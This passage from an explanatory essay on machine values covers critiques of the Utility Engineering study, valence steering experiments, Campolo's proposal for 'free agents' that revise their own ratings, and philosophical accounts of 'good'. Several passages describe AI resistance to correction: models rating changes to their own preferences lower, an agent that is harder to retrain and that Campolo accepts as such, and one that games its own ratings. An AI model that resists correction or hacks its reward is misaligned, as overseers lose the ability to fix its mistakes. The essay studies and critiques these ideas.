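The original prompt doesn't specify what happens to the people in the other option. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic who had rerun some of the experiments argued that a model might treat the options as two pieces of news. News that someone has recovered from malaria also implies that they had it, which is more surprising in the United States than in Nigeria and might suggest an outbreak. A model could therefore rate the American news lower without valuing an American life less.

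The critic added to each option that the other group would die. With this wording, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities, though the rates still weren't exactly one to one. The claim about selfishness has a similar weakness. In a smaller test, GPT-4o-mini rated years of healthy life much higher when they went to "you" than when they went to "you" described as an AI assistant, so it may not have interpreted the plain "you" as an AI.

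Mazeika replied that the prompts deliberately compared states of the world against an assumed background, and that the critic's wording described different states. He thought the questions about lives already implied that only one group would survive, at least when they included the words "who would otherwise die". He agreed that the models don't have a single set of ratings for all contexts. He also said letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one.

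To check whether wording mattered, Mazeika and colleagues had translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, changed the option labels and put long software-engineering logs before them. The ratings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated throughout. But these changes kept the meaning of the outcomes the same, whereas the critic's change made it more explicit. The correlation across a whole list can also stay high when a few ratings shift slightly, and the exchange rates magnify such shifts. The ten-to-one figure therefore seems unreliable, though the broad order of the ratings seems reliable.

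Another problem with forced choice is that a person who rejects both options, or the question itself, still has to pick one. The fitted model can represent indifference as a 50% chance of picking either option, but it cannot represent a refusal to compare them.

### From stated preferences to actions

The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the painting they rated highest more than 60% of the time. Critics objected that no painting was in danger and that the question did not resemble a real emergency. Mazeika answered that what a language model says is effectively what it does. This argument is stronger for a chatbot than for a household robot, which can say that it would move the kettle and then fail to move it.

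Evidence from behaviour is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reported a gap between the rankings and the models' behaviour. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, found a closer connection when they compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour in moving through a virtual environment and choosing conversation topics. The two correlated reliably, but more strongly in some models and conditions than in others, and small changes to the set-up altered the responses.

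Consistent choices also don't guarantee consistent amounts. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested numerical judgements that models made on a person's behalf. If a model estimates that someone would pay $40 for a kettle and $25 for a lamp, it should also estimate that they would pay $15 to swap the lamp for the kettle. The paper concluded that no single set of ratings could faithfully summarise the models' answers. The models were estimating another person's preferences, so the result doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues. But it suggests that a household robot shouldn't rely on a language model's numbers to decide how much risk a cup of tea is worth.

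### Changing the ratings by training

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's ratings with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. A real assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to represent the public. In the simulation, a large Llama model played six citizens for each question, with ages, jobs, incomes and other details from US census data, and each citizen voted. If four of the six chose A, the target for the model being changed was a 67% chance of choosing A.

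They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match these targets. The loss for each question was

−p × ln(model's chance of A) − (1 − p) × ln(model's chance of B),

where p is the assembly's share for A. With p at 67%, the loss is 0.84 if the model gives A a 90% chance and 0.64 if it gives A a 67% chance, so training favours copying the split over always siding with the majority. A second term kept the model's internal activity on ordinary text close to what it had been before.

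Training on 10,196 questions raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% on 2,550 other questions. After training, the model answered open questions with its highest-rated option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. The questions drew on only 373 outcomes, each appearing in an average of about 68 questions, so the test mostly used new pairings of outcomes from the training questions.

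The researchers also shaped the simulated citizens. They made each one a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability, and told the model not to assume far-left views for Democrats or moderate views for Republicans. This asymmetry probably influenced the votes. Mazeika and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models rate changes to their own preferences, by describing futures in which the model's choice between two outcomes had reversed. The larger the model, the more its ratings tended to fall as the reversal grew. The researchers say this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

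### Altering a good-to-bad direction

A probe only reads a network's activity. To test whether that activity affects behaviour, researchers change it and observe how the network behaves. This is called steering. They might average a network's activity while it processes good news, subtract the average for bad news, and treat the difference as a direction from bad to good. If the difference is (0.5, −0.2) and the current activity is (2, 1), adding the difference twice gives (3, 0.6). Real networks use much longer lists of numbers.

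Steering can change the tone of what a model writes. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) added a good-news direction to three small models as they processed neutral prompts, which raised the average valence score in all three. Subtracting it moved between 70% and 84% of the prompts towards negative valence. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), human raters agreed on which texts came from steering towards joy and which towards anger. But the angry texts were barely coherent, scoring 2.4 out of 10 for coherence, while the joyful ones scored 8.5. Both papers measured the mood of text, and a model can write gloomily about something without preferring to avoid it.

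*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) provides more direct evidence, because it measured choices. The researchers steered models along a valence direction during visits to a zone, then measured how strongly the models favoured that zone. Five of the models favoured the zone more when the steering was more positive. Directions for other concepts had smaller effects, and some shifted the choice the same way whether the researchers added or subtracted them.

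The visitor was either the model or a character called Maya. In the three models tested for this, steering Maya's visits changed the model's choice about as much as steering its own, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08. In another version, steering the model's own visits had somewhat more effect. The direction therefore seems to act mainly as a rating of the zone, whoever visits it.

*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B in cases where two values conflicted. Steering shifted the trade-offs the intended way, but only slightly when honesty conflicted with wellbeing. Some random directions also caused large changes. Directions fitted to one pair of values often worked on another pair. The pairs might share a general good-to-bad direction, or the steering might not be specific to the values it is supposed to change.

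Together, these experiments are good evidence that altering a valence direction can change some models' choices. They don't show that the models normally use that direction to produce the ratings that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

### Looking for a zero point

Like Bradley-Terry scores, the fitted ratings in *Utility Engineering* have no zero point, so a rating of −0.5 doesn't imply that a model considers the outcome bad. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model judges the outcomes against its own unstated background assumptions. For example, a model that believes someone has already cured cancer might give a low rating to news of a cure.

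Comparing combinations of objects could in principle locate the zero point on a model's rating scale. If a model ranks a dock and a kettle together above a dock alone, the kettle rates above zero, as long as neither object changes the value of the other.

According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence for valence in language models, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted Thurstonian ratings to models' interactions instead of hypothetical states of the world. They used a technique for locating an absolute zero, which let them call some interactions positive and others negative. They also trained probes on twelve open-weight models and found that larger models had a more coherent order of preferences. Their zero point seems to be the only published one of its kind, and it needs independent confirmation. Even if it is correct for a model's interactions, it wouldn't show where the zero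 falls for other things the model might rate, such as kettles or lives.

### Where an unwritten scale comes from

The ratings depend on training, even though no engineer wrote one for a kayak or for a life in Japan. Larger models from different companies rate the 500 outcomes more similarly than smaller models do, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is a major cause. Most models' ratings of 150 US policy proposals also clustered together on the political left.

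A single model can produce very different scales. When the researchers told a model to answer as a named politician, its ratings as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its ratings as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at 0.13 with its ratings as Donald Trump. The scale measured without such an instruction therefore belongs to the default assistant, whose character developers shape through further training.

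Albus's engineers could look up the weight that made a kettle frightening, but a language model's developers have to test the finished model to find out what its ratings are. They choose its training text, raters and rewards, and these choices produce ratings that perhaps nobody intended. Whether such ratings count as the machine's own is a separate question.

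## Campolo's free agent, which revises its own ratings

Michele Campolo's post *Free agents* (December 2023) describes an agent that starts with its designers' ratings and then revises them by reasoning. The language models that Mazeika and colleagues studied, by contrast, had ratings that neither their developers nor the models had chosen. Campolo has a degree in mathematics and spent four years as a researcher at CEEALAR, a charity that hosts researchers in Blackpool.

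Campolo explains his aim by asking how someone in the year 1500, given the necessary technology, could build an AI that can explain why witch hunts are a terrible idea, when most people nearby think the opposite. A system like Delphi would have learned its ratings from those people. Engineers who wrote the ratings themselves, as Albus proposed, would have needed to know better than their neighbours.

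Campolo argues that an agent that only maximises a given reward, or only follows a rule such as "Do not harm any human", acts on its designers' understanding of good and bad, however well it performs. He calls his alternative a free agent. It is free in what it can think, though its designers could still restrict it to answering questions with yes or no.

### From "bad for me" to "bad for others"

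Campolo's account of human values, published in January 2023, begins with perception. People learn that a rock is a separate object by noticing its edges, colour and weight, and by finding that a hand can move through air but not through rock. They can then combine remembered objects into scenes they have never seen, and eventually form abstract ideas such as mathematics or religion. Other animals do some of this, but their thoughts stay closer to what they perceive.

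Some thoughts, such as hunger, drive behaviour throughout life and hardly change. Judgements about what is worth doing also drive behaviour, but people revise them, as when someone loses their faith and stops praying.

Pleasure and pain lead people to rate many things as good or bad for themselves. Through empathy, generalisation and reflection, they then come to rate things as good or bad for others. For example, a girl who burns her hand on a kettle rates hot kettles as bad for her. Later she sees her brother burned, shares some of his distress, and concludes that burns are bad for anyone.

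*Free agents* adds that people notice patterns in their own behaviour, realise that they could pursue other goals, and ask whether some goals matter more than others. Campolo thinks moral thinking starts with such questions, but he doesn't think they would arise in all circumstances. If no experience ever felt good or bad, people might not form the concepts of good and bad at all, and a human who was the only living thing on Earth might never get beyond "good for me".

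One reader asked whether moral thinking starts more simply, when adults tell children that something is bad. Campolo replied that a free agent's surroundings could include other people. This makes his account more realistic, but an agent that learns from instruction also adopts its teachers' ratings.

Another reader, commenting on the January account, raised a more serious objection to the step to "bad for others". Each person wants to avoid their own suffering, but it doesn't follow that suffering in general is something to avoid. The reader suspected that the inference feels natural only because children learn the word "bad" from angry parents. Campolo answered that adults can distinguish what is bad from what their parents forbade. He added that, to many people who reflect, going from "this feels bad to whoever has it" to "it is bad when many have it" seems more sensible than going to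 "it is good when many have it". He wants an agent that finds the same step sensible. The step doesn't have to be logically valid for this, but designers would have to build in, or train, whatever makes people find it sensible.

### Moral judgement as categorisation

For the psychology, Campolo relies mainly on Peter Tse, who argues that morality depends on the human abilities to use symbols and to generalise to abstract categories. Campolo also draws support from the theory of moral judgement as categorisation, which McHugh, McGann and colleagues published in 2022. On this theory, judging an act to be wrong means placing it in the category "morally wrong", using the same abilities that people use to sort other things. People learn that they can sort acts, events and other people this way, and practice makes the sorting quick and reliable.

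The main evidence is that people may judge the same act differently depending on the context, which a fixed set of principles has trouble explaining. Ordinary categories shift in a similar way. People usually group a chair with furniture, but in an emergency they group it with firewood. The theory can also explain moral dumbfounding, in which people insist that an act is wrong but can't give a reason that survives questioning, much as most people can recognise a game without being able to define the word.

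McHugh and colleagues offer a new reading of mostly existing findings, which other theories of moral judgement also try to explain. If they are right, a machine may not need a special moral faculty, which would support Campolo's case. But their theory only describes how people sort acts, and doesn't establish which way of sorting is correct. Habit also plays a large role in the theory, which could make ratings harder to revise by reflection.

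### Numbers on a graph

The toy model in *Free agents* represents what the agent knows as a graph. Each point is a state of the world, and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. The agent adds points and arrows as it explores. An evaluation, f, gives every state a number, and the agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers. The agent's designers choose the initial evaluation.

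So far, this is close to the standard models of reinforcement learning. Campolo adds a second set of actions, called mental actions, which affect a private workspace instead of the world. The agent can copy data about a state into the workspace, alter it, compare it with something in memory, and store the result. Together these actions can carry out any computation, given enough memory and time. Sometimes the agent stops acting on the world and uses only mental actions, and a sequence of them may end by changing f.

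The agent has to learn how to reason, much as it learns to move. At first it doesn't know what a mental action will do, and it keeps the sequences that prove useful. In a very simple environment, the rules it started with would work just as well as reasoning, so it might never learn to reason and would then keep its designers' ratings permanently.

Suppose a household robot has four states in its graph. It starts in a hallway with a child's drawing on the floor. It can throw the drawing away, pin it to the fridge, or erase its own map of the house. Its designers like clear floors, so they rate the first result +5. They rate the second +4 because pinning takes longer, and the third −6 because the robot would need days to make a new map.

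| State | Initial rating | After the first reflection | After a different reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawing in the bin | +5 | −1 | +5 |
| Drawing on the fridge | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Robot's map erased | −6 | −6 | −1 |

With the initial ratings, the robot throws the drawing away. Later it copies its records of the bin and the erased map into its workspace and compares them. In both, someone has lost something they made and wanted to keep. The robot has always counted this as bad when the loss was its own. It now counts the child's loss too, so the new rating of the bin is 5 + (−6) = −1. From then on, it pins drawings to the fridge.

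This goes further than acquired value in Darwin V, which only gave the robot new signs of what it already counted as good or bad. Here the robot has changed what it counts as bad, without learning anything new about what happens to the drawing.

### What makes a revision an improvement

The last column of the table shows what could happen if the robot noticed a different similarity. Throwing out the drawing and erasing the map both clear away something old. The robot rates clearing up at +5, so it raises its rating of the erased map to −6 + 5 = −1. It keeps throwing drawings away and now cares less about losing its map.

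In both cases the robot finds a similarity between two states and applies the rating of one to the other. Most people would call only the first result moral progress. The toy model allows both because mental actions can compute anything, and it has no rule for deciding which revisions are improvements.

Campolo suggests that consistency is a sound principle for all reasoning, including moral reasoning. Requiring it would rule out some revisions, but neither column of new ratings, since neither contradicts itself. He leaves most principles for the agent to learn, because designers could hardly write enough rules of inference to settle every moral dilemma in advance.

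But learning needs some signal of success. If the agent treats a high rating as success, the easiest mental action to learn would be rating its current state +100. This reward hacking would be easier for Campolo's agent than for Rohde and Di Paolo's, because Campolo's can edit its own scores. If the designers instead use a fixed reward that the agent can't change, their standard determines which habits of reasoning survive. Campolo's model doesn't specify either arrangement.

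Campolo comes closer to describing a mechanism in a story about a robot with two sets of programmed rules. One set determines the robot's actions, and the other stores beliefs about value, such as the belief that yellow is the most important colour. At first these beliefs have no effect. Then a monitor detects that the robot's actions conflict with them. It saves a more suitable action, makes the robot take it the next time the situation arises, and overwrites the old rule. For example, the robot picks yellow shoes instead of red ones on New Year's Eve.

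To get a free agent from this, Campolo replaces the silly rule about yellow with beliefs that the agent reaches by its own learned reasoning. The story shows how simple automatic parts can link beliefs to action, but not how the agent would reach better beliefs than "yellow is best". Campolo concedes that an agent with such a monitor isn't completely free, because its designers supplied the monitor, though they might not foresee the beliefs it acts on.

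Campolo cites an earlier attempt to get a robot to acquire its own goals, an architecture that Riccardo Manzotti and Vincenzo Tagliasco published in 2005. In it, perception influenced which task the robot pursued as well as how it pursued it. In his view, their results resembled classical conditioning, the kind of learning that Edelman compared to Darwin VII's. The results did not show reasoning changing the robot's values.

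### Harder to misuse, harder to correct

Campolo wants such an agent partly because he expects it to resist tampering better than an AI that follows instructions. Someone with the right skills can remove an instruction-following AI's safeguards or replace its ethical code. A free agent's behaviour would rest on many beliefs that support each other, so changing it might require retraining it from the beginning. A malicious developer could look for starting ratings and surroundings that produce a harmful agent, but would then have to hope that its values didn't change again.

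The same property would make a free agent's mistakes harder to correct. Campolo acknowledges that further training would be less effective at adjusting the agent, but accepts this in exchange for making misuse difficult. This seems reasonable if the agent usually ends up with good values. If it doesn't, the owner of the household robot may be unable to persuade it to stop throwing drawings away.

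Campolo claims that a free agent built 500 years ago would have spoken out against witch hunts if it had "just a hint of moral understanding". That condition assumes much of what the design is supposed to achieve. His own example of Alfred, who grows up in a closed cult, suggests how the design could fail. The cult censors other ideas and shapes how Alfred reasons, so he is sure he is immune to bias. A free agent in 1500 that learned from the books and conversation of people who believed in witches might have been in the same position.

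### Scoring sentences twice

Campolo also suggests a test that needs no new kind of agent. An experimenter asks a language model to give some sentences a moral score, tries to get it to reason about morality, then asks it to score them again. To prompt the reasoning, the experimenter might tell the model that it is a language model that could have given other answers, and ask it what matters.

Campolo warns that a change in the scores wouldn't be enough to show independent thinking, because something else might be the main cause. The scores could vary by chance, as language models' choices often do from one attempt to the next. The model could also treat the questions as a hint that its first answers were wrong, or repeat views that are common in its training text.

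Controls would help separate these causes. Suppose the model's score for the sentence "the robot threw away the child's drawing to tidy the hallway" drops from +4 to −2 after moral reflection. In a second conversation, the experimenter replaces the reflection with a discussion of recipes, and the score drops from +4 to +1. At most half of the 6-point drop then comes from the moral content. In a third conversation, the experimenter could ask the model to reflect using a prompt that pushes it toward a higher score. If the score rises, the model is probably following the prompt.

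In 2023 Campolo doubted that the test would work on most models, partly because they lost track of long conversations and partly because companies had trained them so heavily to be friendly. Models now handle long conversations much better, but the training is still an obstacle. A model that already gives the answers its developers consider moral can do little to show that it could have reached them by itself.

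In a more ambitious version, someone tells a model which loss function it was trained to minimise and asks what loss would produce a more moral model. The person then trains a new model to minimise the proposed loss, and repeats the process. Campolo counts the person and the models together as one agent that revises its evaluation. But if the first model's idea of "more moral" is wrong, each round could pass the mistake on to the next.

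### Whether the starting ratings decide the outcome

In the comments on the post, Byrnes told Campolo that he seemed uninterested in the initial evaluation, which Byrnes considers extremely central. Byrnes suspected that Campolo expected all such agents to end up in much the same place wherever they started, and disagreed. He pointed out that people share many values but also have far more in common with each other than with an AI. He also mentioned stories in which sociopaths who were taught to care about others instead learned how other people's values work and used that knowledge to manipulate them.

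Campolo replied that he expects some convergence but doesn't know how much, or from which starting points. He would run agents with different initial ratings in different environments and compare the results. The more the agents converged, the less the initial ratings would interest him.

Such an experiment would look for whether robots that start with different ratings move closer together as they reflect. Suppose one robot rates a drawing in the bin +5 and another rates it −7. If something outside both robots supports a rating of −1, and each reflection moves a robot halfway there, the first goes from +5 to +2, +0.5 and −0.25, and the second from −7 to −4, −2.5 and −1.75. The gap shrinks from 12 to 1.5 in three reflections, and the starting ratings soon make little difference. If reflection only makes each robot's own ratings consistent with one another, the robots have no common target,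 and the gap can last indefinitely.

In Byrnes's theory of valence, each thought that comes up during reflection already has a rating that affects whether the thinker pursues it, which is a reason to expect the second result. The robot that came to care about the child's loss had to find that line of thought worth following. Campolo's best evidence for convergence is human history, which he thinks shows a trend towards more liberal values that is far from random. He cites the philosopher Michael Huemer, who uses "liberal" broadly to mean recognising people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing gratuitous violence.

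Commenters doubted that this trend shows what Campolo needs it to show. People judge the past by their present values, so almost any change that led to those values will look like progress to them. Countries also influence each other, and may copy the values of rich countries because they are rich. One commenter noted that much of the world has also converged on Coca-Cola and jeans. Campolo answered that people couldn't plausibly call some trends, such as rising steel production, moral progress. That is true, but influence between countries could still explain the trend. Agents that reasoned separately and still agreed would be better evidence, and the experiment Campolo proposes is close to this.

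### No room for doubt

Another commenter pointed out that the graph and its numbers can't represent uncertainty, since f gives each state only one number. But *Free agents* claims that a free agent would become morally uncertain, because it would apply what it had learned about reasoning under uncertainty to its own values.

Suppose the robot is 60% confident that throwing the drawing away is worth −1 and 40% confident that it is worth +5. The average is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 5 = +1.4. Leaving the drawing on the floor is worth 0, so a robot that stored only the average would throw it away, even though it believed that throwing it away was probably bad. The commenter proposes that the agent keep several possible sets of ratings, each with a probability, and act cautiously while they conflict. A cautious robot might use the worst likely rating, −1, and leave the drawing where it is.

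To update those probabilities, the agent would also need to know what counts as evidence about value. A culture's beliefs are evidence if right and wrong depend on culture, but may only mislead the agent if they don't. The commenter couldn't tell which view Campolo took, and objected that putting numbers on states assumes that outcomes matter more than acts.

Campolo replied that the toy model is only indicative and that no agent can be completely free of bias. An agent that began by rating states could still conclude that acts are what matter. He thinks a free agent without direct access to moral truth might have to rely on human intuitions as the most reliable evidence available. This is a large concession, because it would bring the agent closer to Delphi, which also started from human judgements.

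### Moving the designers' choice

A third commenter saw no real difference between a free agent and one that maximises a fixed quantity, except that the free agent's behaviour is harder to predict. On this view, Campolo only replaces the problem of finding a safe set of ratings with that of finding a process that learns one, which many researchers were already working on.

Campolo accepts that one could, in theory, describe the whole process as maximising a single fixed function, just as one could describe it as particles obeying the laws of physics. He thinks it may be more useful to describe the ratings as changing, and to use the agent's reasoning to decide what to aim for as well as how to get there.

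The reply fairly defends his vocabulary, but the objection still holds for the agent's dependence on its designers. The hallway robot's makers would choose its initial ratings, its mental actions, when it reflects, and what it learns from. They would control the final ratings only indirectly, so they couldn't easily ensure those ratings were good. The first commenter on uncertainty asked how anyone would choose between several free agents that disagreed. Campolo said no single person should make that decision, which leaves open how a group would make it.

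### The follow-up, and a first trial

In 2025 Campolo added a note to *Free agents*. He still thought the ideas were worth reading, but he was "a bit unsatisfied" with the toy model. It describes a free agent from the outside and leaves many details unspecified. He promised a follow-up for people who wanted to build a free agent.

Campolo published two posts on 27 April 2026, a theoretical account of agents that act morally and a report on about 20 to 30 exchanges with language models, including versions of Gemini, Grok and Mistral. The models tended to answer that consciousness, suffering and wellbeing matter when he asked them to reason as rational, unbiased observers, but their answers were more nihilistic or existentialist when he asked only "Does anything matter?"

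Training for harmlessness might explain the first kind of answer. Campolo doubts that it explains everything, because a version of Mistral that would give instructions for building a bomb answered the moral questions in much the same way. But that model had also learned from human writing about ethics. He agrees that the findings are preliminary and that someone should test models that haven't been trained as assistants. In these exchanges, he also didn't have the models score the same sentences before and after reflection, which the test he proposed in 2023 requires.

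A later post, which seems to be a practical follow-up, replaces the graph with a procedure for language models. Developers start with a model not trained as an assistant, perhaps one whose training text left out moral philosophy and politics. They train it to solve many kinds of problems, but no ethical ones. They then ask it for the strongest arguments that some things matter and the strongest arguments that nothing does, and have it reach a conclusion. Next, they ask the model how they should change it so that it acts on both the conclusion and the reasoning. They make the change and repeat the process until further rounds have little effect.

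Campolo tried only the reasoning step, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which its developer had already given moral training. The model produced an argument that once conscious beings exist, there are real facts about what is good or bad for them. This shows that a current model can carry out the step, but not that it would reach the same conclusion without that training. Nobody seems to have built the agent with the graph, or compared free agents that began with different ratings.

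The procedure supplies the rule that the toy model lacked. The developers read each change the model suggests and make it only if it seems "thoughtful and sensible" to them. This check depends on the developers' own beliefs, which could be mistaken, as those of a developer who believed in witches in 1500 would have been.

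## Whether good and bad can be defined without the designers

Campolo wants an agent that could have told its makers in 1500 that they were wrong about witch hunts. This requires a standard other than the makers' own opinions. Philosophers have proposed several, including what a thing is for, what keeps an organism alive, and moral facts that anyone could discover by reasoning. Others think there is no such standard.

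### Three kinds of independence

A machine's ratings can be independent of its designers in three senses. They would have causal independence if the designers had not caused them. They show divergence if they differ from what the designers prefer. They have an independent standard if they are right or wrong by a measure that doesn't depend on the designers' preferences. The table applies these tests to four outputs.

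| Output | Did the makers cause it? | Does it differ from what they want? | Does some standard hold whatever they want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermometer reads 3°C when its maker hoped for a warm day | Yes | Yes | Yes, the temperature of the air |
| A calculator gives 7 × 8 = 56 | Yes | No | Yes, arithmetic |
| A language model keeps mentioning goblins | Yes | Yes | No |
| A robot rates a hot kettle −3, as its engineers intended | Yes | No | Disputed |

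Disagreement with its designers is weak evidence that a machine has an independent standard, because a broken machine would disagree too. If the hallway robot suddenly rated the stair edge +9, its designers would look for a fault before reconsidering whether falling is bad. An independent standard doesn't require disagreement either, since the calculator has one and agrees with its makers.

A standard that doesn't depend on the designers may still depend on somebody else. If the robot rates a cup of tea by whether the visitor enjoys it, the rating depends on the visitor's taste in tea rather than the designers'.

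### Why every rating has a cause

No built system can be causally independent of its designers. An engineer who writes no ratings still chooses the sensors, the learning rule and the training data. Even an engineer who sets the ratings by rolling dice has chosen that method. Rohde and Di Paolo let evolution produce their agent's performance signal, but they decided what evolution would select for.

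The ratings that Mazeika and colleagues found in language models may look like an exception, because nobody wrote them. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, doubt that the consistency of these ratings is surprising. Developers train the models with methods that assume people choose rationally between options, so the models may choose rationally too. This could explain why the ratings are consistent, but not why a model prefers one outcome to another.

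Giving a machine its values doesn't show that designers decide what is good. Human values also have causes, such as genes, parents and laws. The cause of a belief explains how it arose but doesn't settle whether it is true. For example, a child may correctly believe that 7 is prime only because a teacher said so.

What caused a rating affects how far anyone should trust it. A thermometer stuck at 20°C is sometimes right, but its reading is not evidence of the temperature, because it would read 20°C in a frost too. Similarly, a robot whose engineers told it that paper on the floor is litter will rate the child's drawing as litter whether or not that is right. The witch hunts show that people's ratings are open to the same doubt. An engineer can test a thermometer by cooling the room, but nobody can run a similar test on ratings of good and bad without first knowing the standard.

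### A good knife and a good sunset

One proposal is that the standard comes from the kind of thing being judged. In *Good and Evil*, the philosopher Geach (1956) distinguishes two kinds of adjective. "This is a red book" splits into "this is a book" and "this is red". "This is a big flea" doesn't split this way, because a flea is an animal and a big flea would then be a big animal. Geach calls adjectives like "big" attributive and argues that "good" and "bad" are always attributive. On this view, a thing can't be simply good, but it can be a good knife, a good stomach or a good burglar.

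His test for this applies to machines. If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. But they couldn't learn that it is a good car by combining one report that it is good with another that it is a car. Similarly, a robot can combine the outputs of a colour detector and a car detector, but a goodness detector would need to be given the kind of object it was rating. Albus's design meets this requirement, because it recognises an object before rating it.

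The standard for "good" depends on the kind of thing being judged, but it is not arbitrary. Geach compares "good" to squaring, which multiplies 2 by 2 and 3 by 3. The multiplier changes, but each number has exactly one square. Anyone who learns that a hygrometer measures humidity can likewise work out what makes a good one. The philosopher J. O. Urmson had explored a similar idea in 1950, when he compared calling things good to sorting apples into grades by accepted criteria.

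This approach is attractive mainly because facts can settle the rating. A kettle that leaks and takes twenty minutes to boil is a bad kettle, even if the robot's designers like it. The standard still depends on people, because those who make and use kettles gave them their function, but it does not depend on the robot's designers.

Nobody gave sunsets a function, so a good sunset seems to be one that people enjoy watching, which makes taste the standard again. Geach thinks some words, such as "thing" and "event", are too empty to set any standard. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but Geach considers it senseless to ask whether it was a good event. If he is right, a robot that rates whole states of the world has nothing to measure unless its designers say for whom, or as what, each state is good.

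Standards for each kind of thing also don't give the robot a common scale. A straight, non-slip stair edge is an excellent stair edge, but the robot still needs to rate it −9 as a place to drive. A perfect kettle and a perfect drawing both get top marks for their kind, so the robot can't use those marks to decide which one to rescue from a flood.

Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'*, objects that people do call things good or bad without meaning good or bad of their kind. Someone can think a nuclear missile evil even if it is a very good missile. Judging it as an artefact instead doesn't explain this. Either "artefact", like "event", sets no standard of goodness, or artefacts are good when they work efficiently, in which case the missile is still good. Pigden also imagines being shipwrecked on a distant planet, where some unknown thing keeps supplying wholesome food. The castaway can reasonably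 call it good without knowing whether it is a human, an animal or an intelligent cactus.

A defender of Geach could reply that the castaway means "a good supplier of food", which names a kind. That seems right about the cactus but is less convincing about the missile, because someone who calls the missile evil isn't complaining that it does something badly.

Pigden offers two definitions to cover both uses. A good X is or does, to a high or satisfactory degree, what Xs are required to be or do. A thing is simply good if it is or does what things are required to be or do. The requirements can come from a function, a convention, a person's wishes or morality. When financiers call a counter-revolution good, they mean that it meets their requirements, which is easier to understand than meeting requirements that don't come from anybody.

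### What keeps an organism alive

Living things seem to have requirements that nobody chose. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026), like the enactivists, traces good and bad to their need to maintain themselves. A cell's membrane already separates good from bad by letting food in and keeping toxins out.

Natural selection added more elaborate tests, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. They stop a dangerous action before it kills the animal. A bitter taste makes the animal spit out a berry that could be poisonous. Pain makes it pull back from thorns, and an animal that can imagine the pain avoids the bush. Heylighen holds that these selectors work locally and never add up to one overall number. Like Carruthers's findings, this claim conflicts with Byrnes's single valence signal only if it applies to an animal's final choice as well as to its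 stored values.

The case for a biological standard is that poison is bad for a bacterium whatever any biologist prefers. Likewise, boiling water would injure the toddler in the hallway whether or not the robot's designers cared. A robot that rates the kettle by the injury it could cause therefore has a standard for "bad for the toddler" that doesn't depend on its designers.

Heylighen thinks the robot has no such standard for itself. He says that AI systems have no inherent values, only "acquired preferences" that they learn from people, and that an AI system would stop if the power failed, without trying to restore it. This is true of a language model in a data centre but not of a robot that drives to its dock when its battery is low. Heylighen's stronger point is that such a robot still consists of hard, inert parts that need only electricity, so it has far less to regulate than even a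 bacterium does.

The main objection to any biological definition of "good" comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued in 1903 that the word can't mean any natural property. We can sensibly ask whether an adaptive trait is good, but if "good" meant "adaptive", this would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Heylighen himself writes that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he blames an evolved instinct for dominance for much of the history of wars and coups. These traits may have helped people's ancestors survive, but few people would call them good. Heylighen aims to explain where values came from, which doesn't commit him to the view that whatever evolved is good. When he discusses morality, he appeals to increasingly impartial reasoning, as in Kant's ethics, rather than to fitness.

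Defenders of natural definitions reply that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People who had never heard of hydrogen could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. In the same way, goodness could turn out to be some biological property. But chemists had evidence that water was H₂O, because its composition explains how it behaves, whereas the instinct for dominance is evidence that a trait can be adaptive without being good.

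The weaker claim that biology determines what is good *for* an organism still holds, but it gives the robot a separate rating for each organism affected. Boiling the kettle is good for the visitor who wants tea and fatal to the bacteria in the water. Someone has to decide that the visitor counts and the bacteria don't, and natural selection gives no basis for that choice because it produced both.

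### Moral facts that a machine might discover

Moral realists think there are facts about what is good and bad. *Debate morality is objective* defends this view and defines moral realism as the claim that some moral truths are stance-independent, meaning that they don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels. This is a stricter requirement than independence from the designers, since a standard for kettles can be independent of the people who design them and still depend on the people who use them.

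Realists often compare morality with mathematics. People can know by reasoning that 7 is prime, even though they can't see or touch that fact. *Morality isn't objective* quotes a realist who argues that people learn moral facts by the same rational capacities, so moral knowledge poses no special problem. The post replies that cognitive science already has a roughly adequate account of how people form mathematical beliefs. That reply is incomplete, because explaining how a belief arose doesn't show whether it is true. A more important difference may be that moral philosophers have no procedure comparable to mathematical proof. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and a computer can check a formal one line by line.

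If the realists are right, a machine that reasoned well enough might discover the facts about good and bad and correct its designers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reason to doubt that it would act on those facts. As Heylighen summarises it, an intelligent agent could in theory pursue any goal, however trivial or bizarre. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people.

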